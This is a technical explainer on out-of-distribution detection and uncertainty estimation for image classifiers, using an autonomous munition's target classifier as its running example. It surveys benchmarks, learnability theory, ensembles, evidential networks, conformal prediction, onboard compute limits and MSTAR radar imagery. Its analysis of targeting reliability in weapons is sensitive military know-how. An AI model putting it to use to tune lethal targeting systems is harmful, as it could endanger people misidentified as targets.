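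$$\frac{P(\text{unfamiliar}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x\mid \text{familiar})}$$

The generative model supplies only the denominator of the last fraction. Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with single numbers instead of images. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar numbers exactly scores −2 and 2 as equally strange, although −2 is almost certainly familiar. Its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left of all the data, ranks larger numbers as stranger and reaches an AUROC of 92.1%.

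Their experiments showed the same conflict. As they worsened the fit of the density model underlying the Mahalanobis detector, detection on ImageNet features steadily improved. Among models trained on celebrity photographs, a better fit to the faces did not consistently improve detection of CIFAR-10 images. A modern diffusion model, of the type behind many image generators, also performed very badly as a detector. Zhang and colleagues left generative methods out of OpenOOD, partly because nobody had yet shown that they scale to data like ImageNet.

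### Training on sample outliers

The classifier can also practise on unfamiliar images before deployment. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2018, adds a collection of outliers to the training data and penalises the network unless it spreads its probability evenly over all *K* classes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{familiar}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big]$$

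The three-class classifier would learn to assign about 33% to each class when shown a tractor from the outlier collection, and its confidence then serves as the detector score. This resembles Hein and colleagues' training on noise, but real photographs are more realistic training examples.

How well training on outliers generalizes depends on which outliers are used. In OpenOOD, it raised a CIFAR-100 network's AUROC from 80.3% to 88.3% on images similar to CIFAR-100's, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the training outliers closely resembled one of the test sets. On obviously different images, the AUROC rose less, from 77.8% to 81.4%, and several methods that used no outliers did better.

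Li and colleagues found the same dependence when they gave a network a "none of the above" class. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Outlier exposure can also harm the classifier itself. In another test by Li and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way lost more than 10% accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions, the equivalent of a tank in snow. Training the network to be unsure about a wide range of images seems to have caused the loss.

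### Benchmark results

OpenOOD separates unfamiliar images that resemble the training data from those that are obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 network, the similar images are small photographs of other objects, and the obviously different ones include handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and landscapes. ImageNet has so many classes that its test sets are hard to divide by content, so Zhang and colleagues divided them by how well detectors performed on them. Some of the gap in detector performance between the two ImageNet groups therefore comes from how the groups were chosen.

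The table gives their AUROC figures for standard networks.

| Detector score | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, obviously different | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, obviously different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
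| Confidence after outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | not tested | not tested |

No method scored best on every dataset. ASH, which prunes and adjusts the features before computing the logits, scored best on ImageNet, with 95.7% on obviously different images and 78.2% on similar ones. On similar images for CIFAR-10, it scored only 75.3%, far below plain confidence. A developer therefore cannot assume that the top method in a public ranking will also be the best on aerial photographs.

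A detector with an AUROC near 90% can still make a great many errors. OpenOOD calculates its FPR95 in the opposite direction from the measure used so far. It sets the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar images and counts the familiar images flagged along with them. For confidence on CIFAR-10, *AOE* (2026) reports 48.2% false alarms when the unfamiliar images are similar and 31.7% when they are obviously different. On ImageNet, with obviously different images, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports 51.5% for confidence, 38.4% for energy and 62.9% for Mahalanobis distance. A weapon with error rates like these would hold fire on between a third and two thirds of the genuine tanks, trucks and launchers it encountered.

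Models trained on far more varied data are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues tested DINOv2 with a simple classifier on top, and it beat a network trained only on ImageNet in every comparison. CLIP, which matches images with text, clearly helped when unfamiliar images looked obviously different from familiar ones, but gave mixed results when they looked similar.

Newer detectors make more use of CLIP's ability to match images with text. They compare an image with the names of the known classes and with a list of negative texts, which describe other things. An image that fits a negative text better than it fits any class name is probably unfamiliar. This could work on the harvester, because CLIP was trained on captioned images and may well separate a harvester from a tank even if a three-class network does not. Including a text such as "combine harvester" in the list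 would help.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports strong results for a detector of this type, but the detector still does worse on hard cases than on easy ones. With ImageNet as the familiar data, its AUROC was 96.7% on textures and 84.2% on NINCO, a hand-checked set of new objects. With one type of error held at 5%, the other was 18.2% on textures and 60.9% on NINCO. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 99.97% on handwritten digits and 84.2% on CIFAR-10.

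These tests also leave out known objects that look unusual, such as the tank in snow. Zhang and colleagues ran a harder version in which the familiar images included blurred and otherwise corrupted photographs, drawings of known objects, and newly collected photographs of the same classes. A good detector should accept all of these as familiar. Most detectors lost more than 10 points of AUROC on ImageNet because they often flagged known objects that looked unusual. When the classifier's confidence was used as the score, AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for unfamiliar images that resembled the known classes and from 85.2% to 72.3% for obviously different ones.

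Whether an input counts as unfamiliar depends on what it is compared with. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes the conditions in which a system is approved to operate from the part of those conditions that its training data cover. For a car approved for European roads, a Chinese road sign is outside the approved conditions, while a rare European sign is inside them but the network may never have learned it. A detector that compares inputs with the training data may flag both signs, but only the European one is evidence that the developers collected too little data.

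Benchmark images also come from people who were not trying to fool the detector. Zhang and colleagues warn that attackers can easily defeat existing detectors with deliberately altered inputs, and that adding a detector gives them one more thing to attack. An enemy could try to make a decoy look familiar, or make a real tank look so strange that the weapon does not fire.

### When detection is learnable at all

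Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied mathematically whether better research could eventually produce a detector that works on anything. They call detection learnable if there is a training method whose expected error approaches the lowest that any detector of the chosen type could achieve, as the number of familiar examples grows. The method must succeed for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration, without seeing any unfamiliar examples in training.

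Suppose, for example, that a detector trained only on images of trucks has to flag tractors, and that vehicles can look only three ways, A, B and C. Half of all trucks look like A and half like B, while half of all tractors look like B and half like C. The detector can safely pass A and flag C, but if it passes B it misses half the tractors, and if it flags B it wrongly flags half the trucks. Let α be the share of tractors among the vehicles the camera sees. The overall error rate is α/2 if the detector passes B and (1 − α)/2 if it flags B, so the right choice depends on α. Images of trucks alone can't be used to estimate α, and adding another million of them to the training data wouldn't help.

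Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition. Let *R*<sup>in</sup>(*h*) be the error of a detector *h* on familiar inputs and *R*<sup>out</sup>(*h*) its error on unfamiliar ones. Detection is learnable only if, for every α,

$$\inf_h \big[(1-\alpha)R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where "inf" stands for the lowest value that any available detector can reach or approach. In other words, it must be possible to do as well as possible on both groups at once. In the example, the right side is zero, because a detector that passes everything makes no errors on trucks and one that flags everything makes none on tractors. The left side is the smaller of α/2 and (1 − α)/2. The condition fails, and it fails in the same way whenever familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap and detectors without error exist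 for each group separately.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection can remain unlearnable even if no image could belong to both groups. This holds for any family of detectors with finite VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility, provided the detectors can accept infinitely many different inputs. Ordinary neural networks usually have finite VC dimension. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet that requirement, but there are 256³⁰⁷² possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the guarantee may have little practical use.

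The journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), proves similar limits when success is measured by AUROC. *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (2024) extends the analysis to transformers, the network design behind most current language models and many vision models. Fang and colleagues' theory still supports detection when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They recommend different methods for different situations rather than a universal one.

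Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that part of the pessimism comes from a strict definition, which requires some fixed number of examples to be enough for every possible case. They also consider a weaker standard, under which the training method always finishes but may need more examples for some kinds of data than for others.

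Several negative results become positive if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any input that lies within τ of some training example and flag everything else. It never misses an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the space of familiar images. If that space also has a limited size, even the strict standard can be met. But Garov and Chaudhuri prove that without a minimum distance, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to guarantee even the weaker standard, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

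The winning procedure is a nearest-neighbour detector, so the theory gives some support to a method already in use. But the detector may need an enormous number of examples. Covering a line ten units long at one-unit intervals takes about ten examples, while covering a ten-dimensional cube of the same width takes about ten billion. The assumption fails for the harvester if the detector measures distance in feature space, where the harvester is at distance zero from the tank. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and popular benchmarks happen to have convenient properties. Nobody can check in advance that the objects on a future battlefield will have those properties.

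### Whether the scores measure the right thing

Li and colleagues go further and argue that the usual scores measure the wrong things. Logit scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose, and distance scores measure how unusual the features are. Neither measures whether the image came from outside the training distribution, and the failures described above occur when an image's score doesn't match its origin. On this view, a better formula for the same logits or features will not remove the problem.

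Li and colleagues tried to improve detection by adding the confidence and Mahalanobis scores together. This helped some models on textures but gave no clear advantage on other test sets. Larger models and more training data improved the results, but only slowly on the hardest images. Li and colleagues recommend pretraining on many classes, but say it doesn't solve the underlying problem.

A substitute measurement can still be useful, just as a smoke alarm helps detect fires by measuring particles. Li and colleagues accept that existing detectors sometimes achieve reasonable results, and the OpenOOD figures show that they usually rank obviously different images correctly. Their argument is strongest against treating a high benchmark score as assurance that a detector will work in general, because the score depends on which unfamiliar images the testers chose, and developers can't control what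 a weapon will encounter.

They also see a conflict between recognising changed conditions and coping with them. The less snow, noise or a new camera affects a classifier's output, the harder it is to tell from that output that conditions have changed.

To detect new object types, Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this requires some assumption about what the other distribution contains. Developers who know where a weapon will operate can make a partial assumption by collecting images of the harvesters, buses and construction machines there and training the network to tell them from tanks. This would fix the harvester case but help much less with objects that nobody thought to photograph.

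## Uncertainty estimates and what they guarantee

A neural network's weights start at random values and its training images arrive in random order, so training the target classifier twice would produce two somewhat different networks. Both would almost certainly label an ordinary tank correctly, because they learned from labeled images of tanks. But the training images don't determine how to label a tractor, so one network might answer "tank" and the other "truck". Such disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and would shrink with more or better data.

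If a photograph is so blurred that it could show either a truck or a launcher, the uncertainty is aleatoric. The ambiguity is in the image, so more training photographs would not remove it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and the information it receives. With data from a heat sensor, for example, the model might be able to tell whether the object is a truck or a launcher.

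### Measuring disagreement

The usual way to separate the two kinds starts from entropy, which measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \log p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With three classes it is highest, at log 3 or about 1.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), when each class has a third. For *M* networks that give probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>M</sub> for the same image, the epistemic part is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average of their own entropies:

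$$\text{disagreement} = H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

If one network gives 100% to "tank" and the other gives 100% to "truck", their average is 50% for each, with an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats. Each network's own entropy is zero, so all 0.69 nats count as disagreement. For a blurred vehicle, both networks might give 50% to "truck" and 50% to "launcher". The average again has an entropy of 0.69 nats, but so does each network's prediction, so none of it counts as disagreement. The total entropy is the same in both cases, and only subtracting the networks' own entropy shows that the first is a gap in knowledge.

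The measure fails when the networks make the same mistake. The second tractor photograph, with logits of 6, 2 and 1, got 97.6% for "tank". If another network computes the same logits, the average prediction equals each individual one and the disagreement is zero. The total entropy is also low, at 0.13 nats. Rudner and Toner warn that such agreement gives a false impression of confidence, and that nobody can rule it out for a given ensemble and input. This is a realistic worry for the combine harvester on tracks, since networks trained on the same photographs all have the same reason to recognise tanks by their tracks and a long tube.

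The measure also cannot exceed log *M* for *M* networks, however many classes there are, so its maximum for two networks is log 2. Gillis and Trappenberg cite research showing that the measure can underestimate epistemic uncertainty when there are several classes.

### Where the different answers come from

In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The developer starts with a prior distribution over the weights *w*, and the training data *D* turn it into a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. The prediction averages over all possible weights:

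$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a modern network. One approximation, variational inference, gives each weight a bell curve with its own mean and width, which doubles the number of values to learn. The system then draws several sets of weights from these curves and runs the image through each. Another approximation, Markov chain Monte Carlo, represents the posterior more accurately but takes far more computation. Rudner and Toner point out that these approximations lose the guarantee that exact Bayesian inference would provide.

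Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, is simpler. Many developers already switch off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. They normally stop after training, but with Monte Carlo dropout the system keeps switching units off at random while it processes the same image several times, then compares the answers. How much the answers disagree depends partly on the fraction the developer chose. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) notes that the method is often overconfident in regions the training data did not cover.

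Deep ensembles, introduced by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues in 2017, use the two-network idea directly. The developer trains several complete networks, often five, from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. This has usually worked better than the Bayesian approximations. One explanation, which Gillis and Trappenberg take from Fort and colleagues, is that many different sets of weights fit the training data well. Variational inference and dropout usually explore weights close to one of these sets, while separately trained networks end up at different sets.

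### What happened as the images got worse

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) published the best-known comparison of these methods, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, before most current vision models existed. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on copies of the test photographs with 16 types of damage, such as blur and noise, at five intensities each. They also tested classifiers for text, online advertisements and bacterial DNA.

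For every method, accuracy and calibration both worsened as the damage increased. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the damaged test sets, in percentage points. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of those sets reached or exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
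| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling did well on undamaged and slightly damaged photographs, but its calibration error rose sharply as the damage grew. On the advertising data, it did worse than no correction at all. Ensembles performed best overall, and five networks were enough to achieve most of the improvement. Ovadia and colleagues tested whether the ensembles did better only because they were larger by doubling the number of filters in a single network. This did not improve the network's calibration under medium or heavy damage.

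The DNA test is closer to the tractor problem. The classifiers were trained on ten classes of bacteria, then tested on a mix of those ten and sixty classes that were not in the training data. Ensembles did best, but less than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were correct.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a small comparison. It followed the 2019 procedure with a different network trained on CIFAR-10, and used photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar inputs.

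| Method | ECE, undamaged images | ECE, heaviest damage | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 3.4 | 32.3 | 89.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1 | 25.1 | 88.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.7 | 20.6 | 92.4% |
| BatchEnsemble | 3.2 | 30.8 | 88.8% |

The deep ensemble did best in every comparison and had excellent results on undamaged images, but on the most heavily damaged images it was right only 57.5% of the time, with a calibration error of more than 20 percentage points.

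BatchEnsemble aims to build an ensemble with fewer stored values. Its members share one set of weights, which each member scales using a small set of its own values. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, five separate networks need 5 million values, while five BatchEnsemble members need about 1.01 million. But the members were almost identical. On images of house numbers, a measure of disagreement closely related to the entropy difference was 0.277 for the deep ensemble and 0.010 for BatchEnsemble. BatchEnsemble's inventors had reported better results, which Zamyatin and colleagues attribute largely to bigger networks and longer training.

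Gillis and Trappenberg still treat deep ensembles as the standard for judging other methods. They add that the ensembles' advantage narrows when the individual networks are properly calibrated, and that many comparisons give the ensemble several times as much computation as the methods it is compared with.

### How far a Bayesian last layer helps

A developer can also make only the last layer of a trained network Bayesian. The Laplace approximation does this by putting a bell curve around that layer's trained weights. The more steeply the training penalty rises when the weights change, the narrower the curve, because the data constrain the weights more tightly.

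Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed what this does far from the training data, where an ordinary ReLU network becomes almost certain of some class. For a classifier with two classes and features *G(x)*, let μ be the average last-layer weights and *C* the matrix that describes their uncertainty. The classifier's score is then approximately

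$$z(x) = \frac{\mu \cdot G(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, G(x)^{\top} C\, G(x)}}$$

and its confidence is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−|z|</sup>). When the features grow, the top of the fraction grows in proportion, but so, eventually, does the bottom. The score therefore levels off and the confidence stays below 100%.

The ceiling on confidence can still be very high. With a single feature and an average weight of 1, confidence levels off at about 83% if the weight's standard deviation is 1, but above 99.99% if it is 0.1. Developers can lower the ceiling by increasing the standard deviation, but this also lowers confidence on familiar images.

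The proof covers only two classes, and results with more classes were uneven. Kristiadi and colleagues tested several networks on random noise images scaled by a factor of 2,000. The Bayesian last layer reduced average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for a CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100.0% to 99.9% for a network trained on handwritten digits. In tests with realistic unfamiliar images, it mostly lowered confidence on familiar and unfamiliar images alike. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, but its confidence on its own classes also fell, so the AUROC rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

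Later that year, the same researchers qualified the word "fixes" in their earlier paper's title. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) explains that the variance of a Bayesian ReLU network's output grows with the square of the distance from the data, which is too slow to rule out overconfidence. Their extension makes the variance grow with the cube of the distance. The bottom of the fraction then grows faster than the top, so the classifier ends up maximally uncertain far from the data.

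*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that a Bayesian last layer can be calibrated about as well as an ensemble with negligible extra computation, but Gillis and Trappenberg rate it near or below plain confidence at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The method also treats the features as certain, so if the harvester's features match a tank's, it gets the tank's score.

### Distance-aware networks

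Distance-aware networks are designed to prevent this kind of feature collapse during training. The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), from Liu and colleagues, limits how strongly each layer can stretch its inputs, with the aim of keeping images that are far apart in pixels far apart in the features. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance increases with distance from the training examples. It then shrinks the logits according to that variance.

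With the same square-root rule as above, a variance of 20 would shrink the logits 6, 2 and 1 to about 2.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the confidence in "tank" would fall from 97.6% to 69%. The rule works like a temperature that rises for unfamiliar images and stays low for familiar ones.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) measures epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. A low density of training examples near the image's features indicates epistemic uncertainty, and high entropy in the softmax probabilities indicates aleatoric uncertainty. A tractor should therefore have low density, and the blurred vehicle high entropy. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the best of these single networks detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as deep ensembles, but the results are sensitive to the network's design and training. Distance in pixels is also an imperfect measure of how much the content of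 two images differs, since adding snow can change more pixels than replacing a harvester with a tank.

### The dispute over evidential networks

An evidential network estimates its uncertainty in a single pass, without a distance calculation. Instead of one set of class probabilities, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of probabilities is. In the common version, the network computes an amount of evidence *e<sub>c</sub>* for each of the *K* classes, and

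$$p_c = \frac{e_c + 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad S = \sum_{c=1}^{K}(e_c + 1)$$

where *u* is the epistemic uncertainty. With no evidence for any of the three classes, each gets a third and *u* is 1. With 27 units for truck and 27 for launcher, each gets about 49% and *u* is only 0.05, as it should be for a blurred but familiar vehicle.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many researchers call these networks state of the art for tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs, but objects that the training penalty does not favour reporting the right amount of uncertainty. Suppose people label a kind of image "truck" half the time and "launcher" the other half. A network that puts all its weight on a 50% probability for each label has an average penalty of 0.69. If it instead divides its weight between probabilities of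 20% and 80%, the average penalty rises to 0.92. Spreading the weight raises the penalty however few images the network has seen, so minimising the penalty drives the reported epistemic uncertainty towards zero. Some versions use a penalty that depends only on the average probabilities, not on their spread, so networks with very different values of *u* can have equally low penalties in training.

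In practice, developers add a further training term that rewards the network for keeping its predicted distribution spread out. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses an evidential method to study people's clicks, accepts the proofs against the method but defends it as a heuristic. With the extra term, and if training stops early enough, the network keeps some spread, which can be a useful stand-in for uncertainty. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, agree that the networks can perform well on practical tasks, but conclude that they do so despite poor uncertainty estimates. They suggest improving the method by accounting for uncertainty about the model itself, which gives up some of the saving in computation.

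The defence is reasonable for ranking images from familiar to strange. It is much weaker for making a weapon hold fire when *u* reaches a fixed value, because *u* depends on how heavily the developers weighted the extra term. Basic evidential networks can also be overconfident far from the training data. Variants avoid this by training on sample outliers (prior networks) or by modelling the density of the features (posterior networks).

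Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, trains networks to assign belief to sets of classes, such as "truck or launcher", as well as to single classes. The thesis reports that these networks detect unfamiliar inputs better than traditional approaches do.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a single one. The developer chooses how often the set must contain the right label, for example 90% of the time, and the method mathematically guarantees that rate for any classifier, however bad.

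The developer first sets aside *n* labelled images that played no part in training, called the calibration set. Each gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. If ε is the permitted error rate, the threshold *q* is the *k*-th smallest of these scores, with *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The set for a new image contains every class that meets the threshold:

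$$\mathcal{C}(x) = \{\, c : 1 - p_c(x) \le q \,\}, \qquad P\big(y \in \mathcal{C}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the set contains every class to which the model assigns a probability of at least 30%. A clear photograph of a tank gives {tank}, and the blurred vehicle gives {truck, launcher}. A weapon could wait when the set contains more than one class.

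The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration images and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank among all 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In that case, the set includes the right label.

A tractor violates the assumption. Its correct label is not on the list, so no set can contain it, and the coverage for tractors is 0%. The set doesn't look unusual either. The first tractor photograph, which the model gave a 94% probability of being a truck, produces {truck}, just as a real truck would. An empty set would be a natural warning, but it can't occur with this threshold, because at least one of the three classes always has a probability of a third or more.

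The guarantee also holds only on average across all familiar inputs. If 90% of vehicles are trucks and 10% are launchers, and the sets contain the right label for 95% of trucks but only 45% of launchers, the overall coverage is still 90%.

### An outlier test that bounds only false alarms

Conformal methods can also test whether an image is unfamiliar. The developer chooses any measure of strangeness *t(x)*, such as the Mahalanobis distance, and computes it for *n* familiar images held out from training. The test then finds the new image's place among them:

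$$\text{p-value}(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out images with } t_i \ge t(x)}{n+1}$$

The test flags a new image if its p-value is 5% or less. With 999 held-out images, this happens when at most 49 of them are at least as strange as the new one. A familiar image is equally likely to have any rank among them, so the test flags at most 5% of familiar images on average.

The test limits false alarms but not misses. If 400 of the held-out images are at least as strange as the harvester, its p-value is about 40% and the test does not flag it. Adding held-out images would make the false alarm rate more predictable but would not catch the harvester. The guarantee would hold even if *t(x)* were a random number, though the test would then flag about 5% of tanks and miss about 95% of tractors.

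To bound misses in the same way, developers would need a representative sample of the unfamiliar objects, which they do not have. The limit on false alarms can also fail. For example, if the held-out tanks were all photographed in summer, the test might flag nearly every tank in winter as unfamiliar.

### Guarantees for shifting data

Researchers have extended conformal prediction to data whose distribution changes, and the 2026 review in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* treats this work as a separate field. The extensions replace exchangeability with other assumptions, which are often just as hard to meet in war.

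If developers know how conditions will change, they can give some calibration images more weight. For example, if snow appears in 10% of the calibration images but will appear in half of the images in the field, each snowy image gets a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of about 0.56. This restores the guarantee if the weights are right and the correct label for any given image stays the same. Reweighting can't correct for snow if the calibration set contains no snowy images.

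Another approach adjusts the threshold during use. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* credits adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, with extending coverage guarantees to data that shift over time. After each prediction, the method updates its working error rate:

$$\epsilon_{t+1} = \epsilon_t + \gamma\,(\epsilon - \text{err}_t)$$

Here err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the last set left out the right label and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a mistake lowers the working rate from 10% to 5.5%, which makes the next sets larger. A success raises it to 10.5%. Over many predictions, the average error approaches the target, even if the data change arbitrarily.

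But the method needs the right answer after each prediction, and a munition that destroys itself on impact gets no such feedback. It also needs many predictions. In this example, the average error is certain to be within about 2 points of the target after 1,000 predictions, but after ten the bound is too loose to rule out any average error.

Developers can also allow for a limited amount of unknown change. If the probability of any event differs by at most δ between the calibration data and the field, coverage falls by at most δ. Developers have to supply δ themselves, and the coverage is still an average over all vehicles. With 20 tractors among 1,020 vehicles, δ is about 2%, so coverage falls only from 90% to about 88%, even though the prediction set is wrong for every tractor.

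Rudner and Toner made a broader version of this objection in 2024. The standard assumptions of conformal prediction would not hold in any of their examples of applications where machine learning tends to fail, and users often cannot detect the violation. They also would not rely on training with sample outliers, because the samples cannot cover every kind of unfamiliar input. Ensembles often give good estimates, but Rudner and Toner advise against treating them as reliable where users must trust the system to identify its likely failures.

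That standard is demanding, and Rudner and Toner recommend the methods as an additional layer of safety because they improve uncertainty estimates in most settings. Later research has produced better results on some tests, but no guarantee for inputs that resemble neither the training data nor any outliers the developers collected.

### What a small munition could run

Most of these methods were developed on large computers, while a small munition has limited power, memory and time. In an invented example, an onboard processor needs 20 milliseconds to run the target classifier, whose weights occupy 50 megabytes, and the munition approaches its target at 100 metres per second. The table applies the compute and memory formulas of Ovadia and colleagues to the methods that need repeated passes, assuming five passes run one after another.

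| Method | Time per image | Distance flown | Storage for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 20 ms | 2 m | 50 MB |
| Evidential network | about 20 ms | about 2 m | about 50 MB |
| Bayesian last layer or distance-aware network | somewhat over 20 ms | somewhat over 2 m | somewhat over 50 MB |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100 ms | 10 m | 50 MB |
| Bayesian network (variational) | 100 ms | 10 m | 100 MB |
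| Deep ensemble | 100 ms | 10 m | 250 MB |

Conformal prediction adds almost no computing load to the munition, which only has to compare scores with a stored threshold or list. The developers' main expense is collecting the labelled calibration images.

The choice of Bayesian method greatly affects computing time. Kristiadi and colleagues needed 1.2 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images with an ordinary network and 1.7 seconds when only the last layer was Bayesian. Two versions in which every layer was Bayesian, using 20 samples each, took 100 and 151 seconds.

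A designer could reduce the computation an ensemble needs by running one network on every image and the other four only when the first detects a possible target. In the example, this would add 80 milliseconds, or eight metres of flight, for each possible target. The munition would still have to store all five networks, and the other four would never check a real target that the first had missed.

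## What tests on military imagery show

Most of the results so far come from ordinary photographs. Military systems also use radar and thermal cameras, whose images look very different, and crews may be trying to hide their vehicles. Few open studies test whether a target classifier can identify a military object as unfamiliar. Several of these studies use the same radar images of ten vehicle types, which the US government released in the 1990s.

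### Radar images and the MSTAR vehicles

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and records the echoes. A computer combines the echoes from many points along the flight path as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives a much sharper image than the real antenna could. SAR works at night and through cloud.

A tank in a SAR image is a cluster of bright points, where metal corners reflect the radar pulses, next to a dark shadow that the pulses could not reach. A grainy pattern called speckle covers the image. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, write that different kinds of target look more alike in such images than in photographs. The image also depends heavily on the viewing angle. When the radar points down more steeply, different surfaces reflect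 the pulses and the shadow gets shorter.

The vehicle images come from the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) programme. *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025) says that an aircraft recorded ten vehicle types at downward angles of 15, 17, 30 and 45 degrees. The vehicles include T-62 and T-72 tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a truck and a bulldozer.

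In the standard test, researchers train a classifier on images taken at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15. The best networks classify nearly all of them correctly. For most vehicle types, though, the dataset has 200 to 300 images at each angle, taken from all around the vehicle. If these are evenly spaced, every test image of those types has a training image within one degree of it in direction and two degrees away in elevation. Both sets of images also come from the same sensor, and every test vehicle belongs to one of the ten known types. Lee and Kim say that such scores do not carry over to real use, where datasets are too small, too poor and too incomplete.

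*Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes harder tests built from the same data, with a changed viewing angle, different versions of the T-72 and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, or added noise.

### New angles and new vehicles

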